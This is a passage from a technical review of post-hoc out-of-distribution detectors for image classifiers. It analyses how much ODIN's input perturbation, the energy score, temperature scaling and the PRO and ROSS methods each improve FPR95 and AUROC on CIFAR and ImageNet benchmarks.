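On the CIFAR-100 network, mean FPR95 was 80.41% for MSP, 73.60% for the energy score and 74.64% for ODIN. About three quarters of the energy score's gain over MSP came from cropped LSUN, where FPR95 fell from 66.5% to 35.3%. On the other five sets the average gain was 1.9 points, and on SVHN the energy score was 1.2 points worse. However, AUROC improved on all six sets, and its mean rose from 75.53% to 79.56%, compared with 77.43% for ODIN. On a third network, trained on SVHN, the energy score also lowered mean FPR95, from 22.5% to 13.8%.

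In these results, the energy score roughly matched ODIN on the same networks without perturbation, a backward pass or any settings to tune, which makes it an important baseline for input perturbation.

Liu and colleagues also fine-tuned the networks with auxiliary outliers to widen the gap between the scores of ID images and outliers. This reduced mean FPR95 to 3.32% on CIFAR-10 and 47.55% on CIFAR-100. Fine-tuning changes the networks' weights, so the fine-tuned version is no longer a post-hoc detector.

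### Why the temperature stays at 1

ODIN's high temperature works poorly with the energy score. When Liu and colleagues raised T from 1 to 1000 on the CIFAR-10 network, FPR95 got worse. They explain that a larger T makes the predictions more uniform and the energy scores harder to tell apart.

An approximation shows what is lost. When T is much larger than the logits,

T · log Σᵢ exp(fᵢ / T) ≈ T · log N + average logit

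The first term is the same for every image, so the score ranks images by their average logit alone. An image with logits 10, 4 and 4 would tie with one whose logits are 6, 6 and 6. At a high temperature, the softmax instead ranks images by how far the top logit exceeds the average.

The average logit is also a poor score for ranking inputs because training hardly controls it. In the idealized training step described above, the correct logit rises by exactly as much as the others fall combined, so the average does not change. At the other extreme, as T approaches zero, the energy score becomes the top logit. When the top logit exceeds the rest by several units, the score is already close to the top logit at T = 1.

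The best temperature T is not always 1. In *IGEOOD*, Gomes, Alberge and colleagues (2022) searched for the temperature that rejected the most iSUN outliers. They chose 4.6 and 5.4 for two CIFAR-10 networks, and 1.1 and 1 for two CIFAR-100 networks. But fixing T at 1 requires no validation outliers, which is a practical advantage.

### The gradients of the two scores

A perturbation changes a score through its gradient, and the gradients of log MSP and the energy score behave very differently for confident predictions. Let ∇fᵢ be the gradient of logit i with respect to the pixel values, and let pᵢ be the softmax probability of class i at T = 1. Differentiating log Σᵢ exp(fᵢ) gives each logit's gradient multiplied by exp(fᵢ) and divided by the sum of all the exponentials, which is pᵢ. So

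∇ energy score = Σᵢ pᵢ ∇fᵢ

Since log MSP is the top logit minus the energy score, its gradient is

∇ log MSP = ∇f_ŷ − Σᵢ pᵢ ∇fᵢ = Σ_{i≠ŷ} pᵢ (∇f_ŷ − ∇fᵢ)

where ŷ is the predicted class. The weights in the last sum add up to 1 − p_ŷ. As the top probability approaches 1, they shrink to zero, and the gradient of log MSP shrinks with them as long as the logit gradients stay bounded. The weights in the energy gradient always add up to 1. For a confident prediction, that gradient is close to ∇f_ŷ, so it doesn't vanish just because the classifier is confident.

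Suppose increasing one pixel value raises the top logit at a rate of 3 and lowers every other logit at a rate of 1. The effect on the two scores then depends on the top probability.

| Top probability | Rate for log MSP | Rate for energy score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.500 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.900 | 0.40 | 2.60 |
| 0.995 | 0.02 | 2.98 |

The size of ODIN's step doesn't depend on the size of the gradient, but the resulting increase in the score does. In this example, a step that raises log MSP at T = 1 raises it most for the least confident images. These are more often outliers, so the step would tend to narrow the gap between the scores of outliers and in-distribution images. A step that raises the energy score raises it most for the most confident images. Real images also differ in their logit gradients, which could strengthen or reverse either effect.

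ODIN avoids the vanishing gradient by using a high temperature, which keeps all the probabilities close to 1/N even when the classifier is confident at T = 1. The energy score avoids the vanishing gradient without a high temperature.

A gradient that doesn't vanish is still not enough for better detection. To first order, perturbing the image upward along the energy gradient replaces the energy score with

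energy score + ε · ‖Σᵢ pᵢ ∇fᵢ‖₁

As with ODIN, perturbation helps only if ID images tend to have larger gradient norms than OOD images. Liang and colleagues measured these norms for the softmax score, so their results don't establish whether this holds for the energy score.

Chen and colleagues plotted how MSP and the energy score change around four CIFAR-10 images and four outliers as the pixels move in two random directions. They found that softmax scores such as MSP generally have a more stable landscape than the energy score, and suggest this is because the logits are less directly linked to the training loss. For confident images, a simpler explanation is that the factor 1 − p_ŷ flattens log MSP but not the energy score. The plots cover only eight images. Chen and colleagues' perturbation method works on softmax scores, so they did not test whether perturbing the energy score improves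 detection.

### Energy with and without perturbation

Gomes and colleagues tested the energy score with input perturbation when comparing it with their own detector, IGEOOD. They describe input preprocessing as part of Liu and colleagues' method, but the 2020 energy paper contains no such step. It presents the energy score as parameter-free and compares it, unperturbed, with ODIN. The perturbed energy detector in the IGEOOD experiments is best understood as Liu and colleagues' score combined with ODIN's kind of perturbation.

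The experiments used DenseNet and ResNet-34, each trained separately on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN. Gomes and colleagues tuned the temperature and ε on iSUN, choosing the settings that rejected the most iSUN images at the threshold that accepts 95% of ID images. They then tested each of the six networks on eight other outlier sets, including Gaussian noise. They report the share of outliers rejected, converted here to FPR95. The table compares FPR95, in percent, for the energy score without and with perturbation.

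| Network and training data | FPR95 | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| DenseNet, CIFAR-10 | 34.7 → 35.2 | 92.1 → 91.5 |
| DenseNet, CIFAR-100 | 79.7 → 75.2 | 71.6 → 76.4 |
| DenseNet, SVHN | 29.8 → 29.4 | 90.1 → 89.2 |
| ResNet, CIFAR-10 | 43.7 → 42.3 | 90.4 → 88.7 |
| ResNet, CIFAR-100 | 83.7 → 69.8 | 75.5 → 74.4 |
| ResNet, SVHN | 22.0 → 21.5 | 91.4 → 90.9 |
| Mean | 48.9 → 45.6 | 85.2 → 85.2 |

Mean FPR95 improved by 3.3 points and mean AUROC did not change, but results differed greatly between the networks. FPR95 improved on five of the six networks, while AUROC fell on five. Gomes and colleagues chose the settings by their performance at a single threshold, which may be why the rest of the ranking got slightly worse.

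More than two thirds of the gain in FPR95 came from the ResNet trained on CIFAR-100. Its temperature was 1 without perturbation and 9.1 with it, although the paper describes keeping the temperature from the unperturbed search. The network's 13.9-point improvement therefore can't be credited to the perturbation alone. On the other five networks, the temperature was the same in both tests, and FPR95 improved by an average of 1.3 points.

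The effect on the ResNet also varied greatly with the outlier dataset. FPR95 fell from 78.5% to 55.7% on LSUN but rose from 83.8% to 89.8% on Places365.

The one improvement in AUROC, on the DenseNet trained on CIFAR-100, came mostly from the Gaussian noise test set. Without perturbation, the energy score's AUROC on that set was 19.5%, far worse than chance. The averages imply that perturbation raised it to about 47%, still slightly worse than chance. On the seven sets of real images, the average gain was about 1.6 points.

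Gomes and colleagues also repeated the tuning on the CIFAR-10 DenseNet with nine validation sets, testing on the remaining eight each time. Perturbation improved the energy score's FPR95 with five validation sets and worsened it with four. The changes ranged from 2.6 points better to 1.6 points worse, and the mean FPR95 fell from 32.1% to 31.6%. In the same test, adding perturbation to temperature scaling in ODIN improved the mean FPR95 by 2.2 points.

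A half-point change is too small to interpret with confidence. The paper reports both 34.7% and 35.1% for the unperturbed energy score on this DenseNet with iSUN as the validation set, a difference almost as large. Retraining the network changes results far more. When Gomes and colleagues trained the DenseNet five times with different random seeds, the share of SVHN outliers that the unperturbed energy score rejected had a standard deviation of 9.9 points. Testing the same network with and without perturbation removes much of this variation, but it can't show whether perturbation would help a retrained network as much.

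## How much does input perturbation add to an unperturbed score?

In Gomes and colleagues' tests, perturbation lowered the energy score's mean FPR95 by 3.3 points and left its mean AUROC unchanged. ODIN's reported gains are far larger, but they are measured against plain MSP, which differs from ODIN in temperature as well as perturbation. Isolating the effect of perturbation requires comparing ODIN with the same detector at ε = 0, which is MSP at a high temperature.

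### Separating the perturbation from the temperature

Liang and colleagues plot the separate effects of the temperature T and the perturbation size ε, but they report numbers in an experiment where they tune on one outlier set and test on the others. For the CIFAR-10 networks, tuning on cropped LSUN gave T = 1000 and ε = 0, so that detector uses only the temperature. Tuning on iSUN gave the same temperature, with ε = 0.0014 for the DenseNet and 0.0008 for WRN-28-10. For each network, the two detectors therefore differ only in the perturbation.

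The table gives FPR95 in percent, first for MSP, then for the high temperature alone, then for the high temperature with perturbation.

| Outliers | DenseNet | WRN-28-10 |
|---|---|---|
| TinyImageNet, cropped | 34.7 → 6.6 → 4.3 | 38.9 → 27.1 → 24.1 |
| TinyImageNet, resized | 40.7 → 14.9 → 7.5 | 45.6 → 32.9 → 25.8 |
| LSUN, cropped | 39.3 → 8.1 → 13.8 | 35.0 → 21.8 → 28.9 |
| LSUN, resized | 33.6 → 10.4 → 4.8 | 35.0 → 25.6 → 18.0 |
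| iSUN | 37.2 → 12.6 → 6.3 | 40.6 → 28.9 → 21.3 |
| Mean | 37.1 → 10.5 → 7.3 | 39.0 → 27.3 → 23.6 |

The first DenseNet entry is ODIN's best-known result, the fall in FPR95 from 34.7% to 4.3%. Temperature scaling alone lowered it to 6.6%, so the perturbation contributed 2.3 of the 30.4 points. Averaged over the five sets, the perturbation contributed 3.2 of 29.8 points on the DenseNet and 3.6 of 15.4 on WRN-28-10. Gomes and colleagues' average for a CIFAR-10 DenseNet was similar, at 2.2 points.

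These averages combine improvements and losses. On cropped LSUN, the perturbation worsened FPR95 by 5.7 points on the DenseNet and 7.1 on WRN-28-10. On the other four sets, it improved FPR95 by 2.3 to 7.6 points. For the DenseNet, it roughly halved the number of resized TinyImageNet, resized LSUN and iSUN images that the temperature-scaled score missed. So the perturbation explains little of the headline gain over MSP, but it can remove a large share of the remaining errors.

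(Two DenseNet figures differ slightly from the paper's main results, which give 8.7% for ODIN on cropped LSUN and 3.8% on resized LSUN.)

This split credits temperature first, so any of its gain that perturbation at T = 1 could also achieve is still attributed to temperature. The roughly three points are what perturbation adds to a temperature-scaled score, and it may add more to plain MSP.

In a few of the tests, the paper's settings leave the perturbation as the only difference from MSP. For the DenseNet trained on CIFAR-100, Liang and colleagues list T = 1 for both noise sets. FPR95 on Gaussian noise fell from 95.4% to 0.2%, and the drop on uniform noise was similar. But the released instructions give T = 1000 here, so it is less certain that the perturbation caused the whole drop. Results on random noise may also not carry over to photographs.

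The paper also reports results at T = 1 for a harder test, in which the outliers resemble the training data. Liang and colleagues trained three networks on 80 of the CIFAR-100 classes and used the other 20 as outliers. The perturbation helped a little, and only with a very small step. The best ε was between 0.00005 and 0.0002, at most a seventh of the usual 0.0014. FPR95 fell by 2.1 to 4.0 points but stayed close to 80%, and AUROC rose by 1.2 or 1.3 points.

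At both T = 1 and T = 1000, the DenseNet's ID images had larger gradients, on average, than outliers with the same softmax score. This may explain why perturbation helps even at T = 1, where confident predictions have small gradients.

*Generalized ODIN* offers broader support for perturbation by testing several detection scores with and without it, choosing the perturbation size on ID images alone. It reports that perturbation improves or maintains performance for all of them, including MSP, ODIN's score and a score based on the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far an image's internal features lie from those of the known classes. "Maintains" includes cases with no gain, so the paper claims only that perturbation does not worsen detection with these scores.

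### Detectors called ODIN that perturb nothing

The networks in the ODIN paper classify images of 32 × 32 pixels or smaller. Two detector papers from 2021 used ODIN as a baseline on ImageNet, found no benefit from the perturbation, and set ε to 0 for those tests. One introduced GradNorm, the gradient-based detector mentioned earlier, and the other introduced DICE, which discards some of the weights in the network's last layer before computing the logits. Yixuan Li, who co-wrote the ODIN paper, also co-wrote both of these, so each team included someone who knew the method.

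Their ImageNet results for "ODIN" are therefore results for temperature-scaled MSP. Anyone who runs the `detectors` library with its default settings, T = 1000 and ε = 0, also gets temperature-scaled MSP. Tuning ε can turn the perturbation on, since the library's suggested search range is 0 to 0.005. The default ε in `pytorch-ood` is 0.05, so a published ODIN result is hard to interpret without its ε.

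Kazanskii and Kasianov (2025), in *Prior Distribution and Model Confidence*, reran ODIN on two ImageNet classifiers, a ResNet-101 and a small vision transformer called DeiT-Tiny. For each classifier and each of two outlier sets, they tried temperatures of 1, 10 and 100 with ε values of 0, 0.001 and 0.002, and kept the pair with the best AUROC. The best pair had ε = 0 in all four searches and T = 1 in three of them, which makes the tuned ODIN identical to MSP in those three.

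This agrees with the two earlier papers but is weak evidence about unknown classes. One outlier set, ImageNet-V2, contains new photographs of ImageNet's classes. The other, ObjectNet, shows everyday objects in unusual settings, and Kazanskii and Kasianov kept only the classes it shares with ImageNet. Both sets are therefore in-distribution under the class-based definition used in most OOD research. ODIN's AUROC on ImageNet-V2 was only 59% to 62%, so there was little separation for a perturbation to improve. The search also stopped at T = 100, although ODIN's ranking on the CIFAR networks had nearly stopped changing by that temperature.

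### ODIN and four unperturbed scores

Zhang and colleagues made the widest comparison, testing the scores on the same trained classifiers. They used ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-200, a 200-class subset of ImageNet, and averaged the results over three training runs. For the full ImageNet, they used one pretrained ResNet-50. The table gives AUROC in percent.

| Training data | Outliers | MSP | Temperature scaling | Maximum logit | Energy | ODIN |
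|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Near | 88.03 | 88.09 | 87.52 | 87.58 | 82.87 |
| CIFAR-10 | Far | 90.73 | 90.97 | 91.10 | 91.21 | 87.96 |
| CIFAR-100 | Near | 80.27 | 80.90 | 81.05 | 80.91 | 79.90 |
| CIFAR-100 | Far | 77.76 | 78.74 | 79.7 | 79.77 | 79.28 |
| ImageNet-200 | Near | 83.34 | 83.69 | 82.90 | 82.50 | 80.27 |
| ImageNet-200 | Far | 90.13 | 90.82 | 91.11 | 90.86 | 91.71 |
| ImageNet | Near | 76.02 | 77.14 | 76.46 | 75.89 | 74.75 |
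| ImageNet | Far | 85.23 | 87.56 | 89.57 | 89.47 | 89.47 |

The maximum-logit figure for CIFAR-100 far-OOD is the one that Chen and colleagues report for the same benchmark.

On near-OOD data, ODIN has the lowest AUROC of the five scores on every benchmark, below even plain MSP. On far-OOD data, ODIN comes last on CIFAR-10 and first on ImageNet-200, while on ImageNet it scores far above MSP but level with the energy score.

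The difference between ODIN and temperature scaling doesn't isolate the effect of the perturbation, because the two can also differ in temperature. The temperature-scaling results use a temperature chosen for calibration, usually far below ODIN's 1000. ODIN scores 1.9 points higher on ImageNet far-OOD, but the maximum logit reaches 89.57% on the same data with no perturbation, which suggests that the gain comes from the higher temperature.

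### Why the maximum logit can stand in for unperturbed ODIN

At a very high temperature and without perturbation, ODIN ranks images by the top logit minus the average logit. The maximum-logit detector ranks them by the top logit alone. If the average logit is the same for every image, the two rankings are identical.

Ordinary training tends to make the average logit nearly the same across images. The last layer computes each logit as a weighted sum of the image's internal features, plus a constant. The changes that the loss makes to these weights add up to zero over the classes, just as the changes to the logits did in the idealized training step. The loss therefore never changes the average of the classes' weights.

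Weight decay, a standard part of training, shrinks all the weights slightly at each step, so it does change this average. Nothing counteracts this, so the average shrinks toward zero and the average logit shrinks with it. The top logit doesn't shrink in the same way, because the loss keeps restoring the differences between the classes.

The match is close but not exact. The average may not have reached zero by the end of training, and some training recipes exempt part of the last layer from weight decay. At a finite temperature, uneven gaps between the logits also slightly affect ODIN's ranking.

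If the maximum logit is a fair substitute for ODIN's score without perturbation, the perturbation lowered AUROC in seven of the eight comparisons. The average loss was 2.5 points on near-OOD data and 0.8 on far-OOD data. The largest loss was 4.65 points, on CIFAR-10 near-OOD, well beyond the variation between training runs (standard deviation 1.85 points for ODIN and 0.47 for the maximum logit). The one gain was 0.6 points, on ImageNet-200 far-OOD.

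### The search had no zero

These losses depend on the values of ε that the benchmark allowed. OpenOOD's automatic search tries each setting on a fixed list and keeps the one with the best AUROC on validation data. *Image-based Outlier Synthesis With Training Data* (Regmi, 2026) gives the benchmark's ε values for ODIN as 0.0014 and 0.0028. The list does not include zero, so the search could not turn the perturbation off even when it was harmful.

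The original ODIN search had no such restriction. But in Zhang and colleagues' results, ODIN can perform worse than its unperturbed form on both the validation and test data, so their figures understate what a fully tuned ODIN would achieve.

The benchmark's list also has no nonzero values below 0.0014. Liang and colleagues found a best ε as low as 0.0004 on one of their CIFAR-10 networks, and at most 0.0002 when the outliers were held-out CIFAR-100 classes. The benchmark's near-OOD results show that a step of 0.0014 or more is harmful on these classifiers, but a much smaller step might still help.

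One pair of datasets, CIFAR-10 with CIFAR-100 as the outliers, appears in both papers. Liang and colleagues report that ODIN improved AUROC from 89.0% to 89.8% and FPR95 from 57.1% to 47.2% with a DenseNet. Regmi reports that AUROC fell from 87.2% with MSP to 82.2% with ODIN, using the benchmark's ResNet-18 classifiers. The networks differ, and Liang and colleagues do not list their settings for this pair, so the cause of the reversal is unclear, but their result shows that ODIN does not always do badly on these outliers.

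### Perturbing a single colour value

Experiments on a variant of ODIN come close to the missing test at ε = 0. Regmi proposed i-ODIN, which perturbs only the parts of the image where the gradient is largest, to focus on the features that matter most to the classifier. Of the amounts of perturbation compared, changing just one colour value in the whole image gave the best results. Even a small CIFAR image has thousands of these values, so this version leaves the image almost unchanged.

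The unperturbed score had a higher AUROC than full ODIN on near-OOD data on all four benchmarks, by 1.2 to 5.1 points. On far-OOD data, it was higher by 3.0 points on CIFAR-10, 0.4 on CIFAR-100 and 0.2 on ImageNet, but lower by 0.6 on ImageNet-200. In all eight comparisons, its AUROC was within half a point of that of the maximum logit.

Regmi presents this as a benefit of choosing the right place to perturb. A simpler explanation is that i-ODIN does better because it hardly perturbs the image. It keeps only one of the gradient entries that contribute to ODIN's first-order increase in the score. i-ODIN's results are close to those of the maximum logit, which fits this explanation and also supports using the maximum logit as a stand-in for unperturbed ODIN. A run at exactly ε = 0 would show whether keeping that one entry makes any difference.

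The results for individual outlier sets show where full perturbation helps. The table gives AUROC in percent for the two CIFAR benchmarks, first with one perturbed value and then with all of them.

| Outliers | CIFAR-10 classifier | CIFAR-100 classifier |
|---|---|---|
| The other CIFAR dataset | 86.9 → 82.2 | 79.2 → 78.2 |
| TinyImageNet | 89.0 → 83.6 | 83.0 → 81.6 |
| Handwritten digits | 93.5 → 95.2 | 78.9 → 83.8 |
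| House numbers (SVHN) | 91.6 → 84.6 | 81.6 → 74.5 |
| Textures | 89.8 → 86.9 | 78.5 → 79.3 |
| Scenes (Places365) | 89.2 → 85.1 | 79.8 → 79.5 |

Full perturbation improved detection of handwritten digits by 4.9 points with the CIFAR-100 classifier, but worsened detection of house numbers by 7.0 points with both classifiers. The 1.8-point gain on handwritten digits with the CIFAR-10 classifier is smaller than the variation between training runs. Neither the subject of the pictures nor the label "far-OOD" is enough to predict whether perturbation will help.

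On the two ImageNet benchmarks, full perturbation gave its clearest gain on iNaturalist, a collection of plant and animal photographs, where it raised AUROC from 93.2% to 94.4% with the ImageNet-200 classifier. With the full ImageNet classifier, it lowered AUROC on the same photographs by 0.2 points. Across all four benchmarks, full perturbation lowered AUROC on all eight near-OOD sets and on seven of the 14 far-OOD sets, and raised it on the other seven.

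Regmi also tested the CIFAR-10 classifier on iSUN, which the benchmark leaves out. ODIN reached 94.6%, compared with 93.2% for the maximum logit and 93.3% for the energy score. iSUN is one of the sets on which the perturbation helped in the original ODIN paper, so that result carried over to a different network.

These figures also suggest that the benchmark's search would probably have turned the perturbation off for three of the four kinds of classifier if its list of perturbation sizes had included zero. The search uses validation outliers from TinyImageNet for the CIFAR classifiers and from OpenImage-O, a varied collection of photographs, for the ImageNet ones. On test images from those sources, the nearly unperturbed version did better by 5.4 points on CIFAR-10, 1.3 on CIFAR-100 and 1.0 on ImageNet. This inference assumes that the validation images behave like the test images.

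On ImageNet-200, tuning would probably have kept the perturbation, because full perturbation was 0.4 points better on OpenImage-O. The same setting lowered AUROC on ImageNet-200's near-OOD sets by 2.7 points. Even with zero among the candidate perturbation sizes, tuning on far-OOD images could have selected a perturbation that makes near-OOD images harder to detect.

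## Should the perturbation raise the classifier's confidence or lower it?

To first order, ODIN's step raises an image's score by ε times the gradient norm, and a step in the opposite direction lowers it by the same amount. On the OpenOOD benchmark, ODIN's step lowered AUROC more often than it raised it, which makes the opposite step worth trying. Chen and colleagues tried it in 2025 with PRO (perturbation-rectified OOD detection).

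### How PRO works

PRO builds on an existing detection score g, such as MSP, where a higher value means the input is more likely to be in-distribution. Its two settings are the step size ε and the number of steps K.

1. Run the original image x₀ through the network and record its score.
2. Compute the gradient of the score with respect to the pixel values.
3. Move every pixel value by ε in the direction that lowers the score.
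4. Run the changed image through the network and record the new score.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 from the changed image until there have been K moves, then use the lowest of the K + 1 recorded scores.

Step 3 as a formula is

xₜ₊₁ = xₜ − ε · sign(∇g(xₜ))

PRO takes the minimum of K + 1 scores, including the original, so it can lower an image's score but never raise it. The minimum is needed because a step against the gradient does not always lower the score. When Chen and colleagues used a large step, the scores of many outliers went up.

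They describe the result as an estimate of the lowest score within a distance ε of the image. But the K steps can change a pixel value by as much as Kε, because the algorithm doesn't limit the total change to ε. The size of the search therefore depends on both K and ε.

PRO needs K + 1 forward passes and K backward passes. With K = 5, a typical setting on CIFAR-10, it needs six forward and five backward passes, while ODIN needs two forward passes and one backward pass, and MSP needs one forward pass.

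Chen and colleagues applied PRO to four scores, all of which use the softmax probabilities: MSP, MSP with a temperature, entropy, and a variant of entropy called GEN. Entropy measures how evenly the classifier spreads its probability over the classes. GEN is

−Σⱼ pⱼ^γ (1 − pⱼ)^γ

where the sum runs over the M largest probabilities. With γ = 0.1, their setting for CIFAR-10, a class with a probability of 0.001 contributes 0.50 to the sum and a class with a probability of 0.000001 contributes 0.25. GEN therefore still responds to differences between very unlikely classes, which hardly affect MSP.

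### Why outliers might lose more confidence

PRO depends on the claim that a small perturbation changes the scores of outliers more, on average, than those of ID images. Chen and colleagues support this claim with plots of how far MSP shifts on CIFAR-10 networks after one perturbation step. They argue that the difference arises because training makes the score smooth around the kinds of image the network has seen, but not around outliers.

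For adversarially trained networks they also derive a bound. Adversarial training minimizes the loss on the worst nearby version of each training image instead of on the image itself. Suppose the average of this worst-case loss is below some number ℰ. The loss is −log p_y, where p_y is the probability of the true class, so the lowest value of log p_y near an image is above −ℰ on average. The exponential function is convex, so Jensen's inequality gives

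average of the lowest p_y > exp(−ℰ)

If ℰ is 0.2, for example, the lowest p_y averages more than 0.82. To turn this into a bound on MSP, Chen and colleagues assume that the top class is the true one. This assumption is false for misclassified images, but the bound holds without it, because the top probability is never lower than the true class's probability.

A more serious limit is that the bound covers only ID images. It keeps their scores from falling far on average but doesn't imply that outliers' scores will fall.

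### The gains on CIFAR-10

Chen and colleagues tested PRO with the OpenOOD code and its CIFAR-10 classifiers, three ResNet-18s trained in separate runs. OpenOOD v1.5 treats outliers as the positive class, so FPR95 in this section is the share of ID images that a detector wrongly flags when it catches 95% of the outliers. The table gives mean percentages over six outlier sets for these standard networks and one robust network.

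| Detector | Standard: FPR95 | Standard: AUROC | Robust: FPR95 | Robust: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 37.21 | 89.83 | 32.85 | 91.63 |
| MSP with PRO | 31.38 | 90.06 | 26.36 | 91.62 |
| GEN | 41.04 | 90.30 | 42.85 | 92.14 |
| GEN with PRO | 29.60 | 91.79 | 19.82 | 95.00 |
| Nearest neighbour | 27.52 | 92.19 | 30.04 | 93.27 |
| ODIN | 63.81 | 86.26 | 68.73 | 78.77 |

On the standard networks, PRO improved GEN's FPR95 by 11.4 points and its AUROC by 1.5. GEN alone has a worse FPR95 than MSP, so the gain over plain MSP is smaller, at 7.6 points. FPR95 improves so much more than AUROC partly because it is measured here at the threshold that catches 95% of the outliers. That threshold has to lie above all but the most confident 5% of them, so FPR95 improves a lot when PRO lowers the scores of a few very confident outliers.

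The nearest-neighbour detector did slightly better without changing the image. It compares an image's internal features with those of stored training images and flags the image if even the closest ones are far away. Unlike PRO, it needs access to training data. On the two near-OOD sets, GEN with PRO had an AUROC of 90.7% and nearest neighbour had 90.6%.

### Robust networks

PRO's best result, an FPR95 of 19.82%, comes from a network in RobustBench, a public collection of classifiers that stay accurate on altered images. There PRO lowered GEN's FPR95 by 23.0 points, twice as much as on the standard networks. Chen and colleagues take this as a sign that robust training and PRO work well together.

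The comparison can't isolate the effect of robust training. Plain MSP also does better on this network, by 4.4 points in FPR95. The robust figures come from a single trained copy, while the standard ones are averages over three. The robust networks also include WideResNets rather than the benchmark's ResNet-18. Chen and colleagues call the network adversarially trained, but they chose it for its accuracy under common corruptions, which is a weaker property than the worst-case stability their bound assumes.

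Chen and colleagues report results for three more robust CIFAR-10 networks in their supplement, and none shows the large gain seen on the first. PRO worsened GEN's FPR95 on two of them, from 21.4% to 23.9% and from 25.2% to 27.2%, and improved it on the third, from 24.2% to 23.9%. AUROC rose on all three, by 0.1 to 0.5 points. Unperturbed GEN was already far better on these networks than on the first robust one, so PRO had less room to improve it.

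Separating the effect of training from chance would take many more networks. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026) ran 21 detectors, including ODIN but not PRO, on 56 ResNet-50 classifiers trained with different recipes.

### Small gains on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet

On the standard CIFAR-100 classifiers, PRO changed GEN's mean FPR95 from 55.95% to 55.66% and its AUROC from 80.23% to 80.32%. On four robust CIFAR-100 networks, the change in AUROC ranged from a loss of 0.3 points to a gain of 0.6.

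The ImageNet results are mixed. On the standard ResNet-50, PRO raised MSP's AUROC from 76.0% to 76.9% on near-OOD data and from 85.2% to 85.5% on far-OOD data. It slightly lowered GEN's, from 76.9% to 76.6% on near-OOD data and from 89.8% to 89.3% on far-OOD data. Chen and colleagues found that the same step shifts the scores of ID images more as the number of classes grows, which makes them less distinct from outliers. Classifiers with more classes also tend to be less confident about ID images, which may explain the larger shifts.

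PRO's step size ε and number of steps K were chosen on the benchmark's validation data, which includes outliers. The search covered step sizes from 0.00005 to 0.01, measured on standardized pixel values, and capped K at 7 to limit computation. The example settings for GEN on CIFAR-10 are ε = 0.001 and K = 5. Standardization stretches CIFAR-10's pixel values about fourfold, so five such steps move a pixel by at most about 0.00125 on the original scale, close to ODIN's usual 0.0014. PRO's advantage over ODIN therefore doesn't come from a much smaller total movement.

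For temperature-scaled MSP on ImageNet, the example settings are a single step and ε = 0.00001, which is below the stated range for ε. These settings leave the image almost unchanged, so they nearly disable PRO's perturbation. The benchmark's search for ODIN had no such option. Some of PRO's lead over ODIN may therefore come from the wider search rather than the direction of its perturbation.

### Do ODIN and PRO contradict each other?

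Liang and colleagues found larger gradients for ID images, which favours raising the score, while Chen and colleagues found larger shifts for outliers, which favours lowering it. Both findings can be true because they concern different scores. ODIN's high temperature keeps the scores of confident predictions responsive, whereas the MSP of such predictions barely moves at T = 1. ID images get confident predictions more often, so at T = 1 their scores can move less than those of outliers even if their logits move just as much.

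This effect alone would not improve detection, though. As with ODIN, the perturbation has to separate images with similar scores, so lowering the score helps only if outliers' scores fall further than those of ID images that started with the same score. But on Liang and colleagues' DenseNet, ID images had larger gradients than outliers with similar scores, at both T = 1 and T = 1000.

In *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*, Kalita and Singh (2026) prove a similar condition for the related task of telling a classifier's correct predictions from its errors. Among images with the same logits, the reaction to a perturbation is useful only if it tends to differ between correct and incorrect predictions. On ordinary images with a similar gap between the top two logits, the size of the reaction separated the two barely better than chance, with an AUROC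 of 51.5%.

PRO's results also show that it doesn't need a score near its maximum. It did best with GEN at γ = 0.1, a score that still changes when the classifier is confident. For temperature-scaled MSP on CIFAR-10, Chen and colleagues list T = 1000, the same temperature as in the original ODIN. That version of PRO had a mean AUROC of 91.5% on the standard networks, compared with 89.9% for the maximum logit, which stands in for the unperturbed score at this temperature, and 86.3% for ODIN. Lowering the score therefore helped on these networks and raising it hurt, and the difference in temperature can't fully explain this.

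Chen and colleagues argue that ODIN is weak because it gives near-OOD images false confidence while the scores of ID images, already high, stay the same. In *Gradient Short-Circuit*, Gu, Qiao and Li (2025) found a related problem. The gradients for raising the predicted class's score point in fairly consistent directions around an ID image but in conflicting directions around an outlier, and they can inflate the outlier's confidence.

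The results for individual outlier sets support part of this account. The table gives the change in AUROC, in points, from each kind of perturbation on the benchmark's standard networks. It compares ODIN with i-ODIN, the version that changes a single colour value, and compares GEN with and without PRO.

| Outliers | CIFAR-10: raising (ODIN) | CIFAR-10: lowering (PRO) | CIFAR-100: raising (ODIN) | CIFAR-100: lowering (PRO) |
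|---|---|---|---|---|
| The other CIFAR dataset | −4.7 | +2.3 | −1.0 | −0.1 |
| TinyImageNet | −5.4 | +2.7 | −1.4 | +0.2 |
| Handwritten digits | +1.8 | −0.9 | +4.9 | −2.5 |
| House numbers (SVHN) | −7.0 | +2.5 | −7.0 | +4.1 |
| Textures | −2.9 | +0.1 | +0.8 | −0.9 |
| Scenes (Places365) | −4.1 | +2.3 | −0.3 | −0.2 |

In ten of the twelve cases, the two changes have opposite signs. The first-order formula predicts this if both methods depend on which group has the larger gradients among images with similar scores. When the outliers are handwritten digits, the ID images seem to have larger gradients, so raising the score helps. When they are house numbers, the outliers seem to have larger gradients, so lowering the score helps. The signs are more informative than the sizes, because some of the changes are small and the two methods start from different scores.

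ODIN hurts detection on every near-OOD set here, as Chen and colleagues argue. But its largest losses are on house numbers, which count as far-OOD, and at T = 1000 the scores of ID images are not stuck at a maximum. The better direction depends on the network and the outliers, and an operator usually doesn't know the outliers in advance.

### Perturbations without a direction

A detector can also measure how much the score changes under perturbation without choosing a direction. *A Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Framework via Synergistic Smoothing* (Stoica, Hekal and Lomuscio, 2026) proposes ROSS, which makes 25 copies of an image, adds random noise to each, and scores them all. It takes the median score and adds a bonus if the scores vary little and the median is already fairly high. ROSS needs no gradients, and a graphics card can process the 25 copies together.

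With light noise, ROSS raised GEN's mean AUROC on CIFAR-10 from 90.30% to 91.15%, while PRO raised it to 91.79%. ROSS therefore achieved more than half of PRO's gain without using a gradient. With the heavier noise that Stoica and colleagues prefer for resisting attacks, AUROC fell to 84.72%.

They also tested the stability of the GEN score on its own, treating more stable images as more likely to be in-distribution. AUROC was 70.5% on CIFAR-10, but 34.4% on CIFAR-100 and 38.4% on ImageNet. Values below 50% mean that the outliers were usually more stable. PRO's premise therefore held on CIFAR-10 but was reversed on the other two datasets, at least for random noise of this size. PRO's gains are also smaller on those two datasets.

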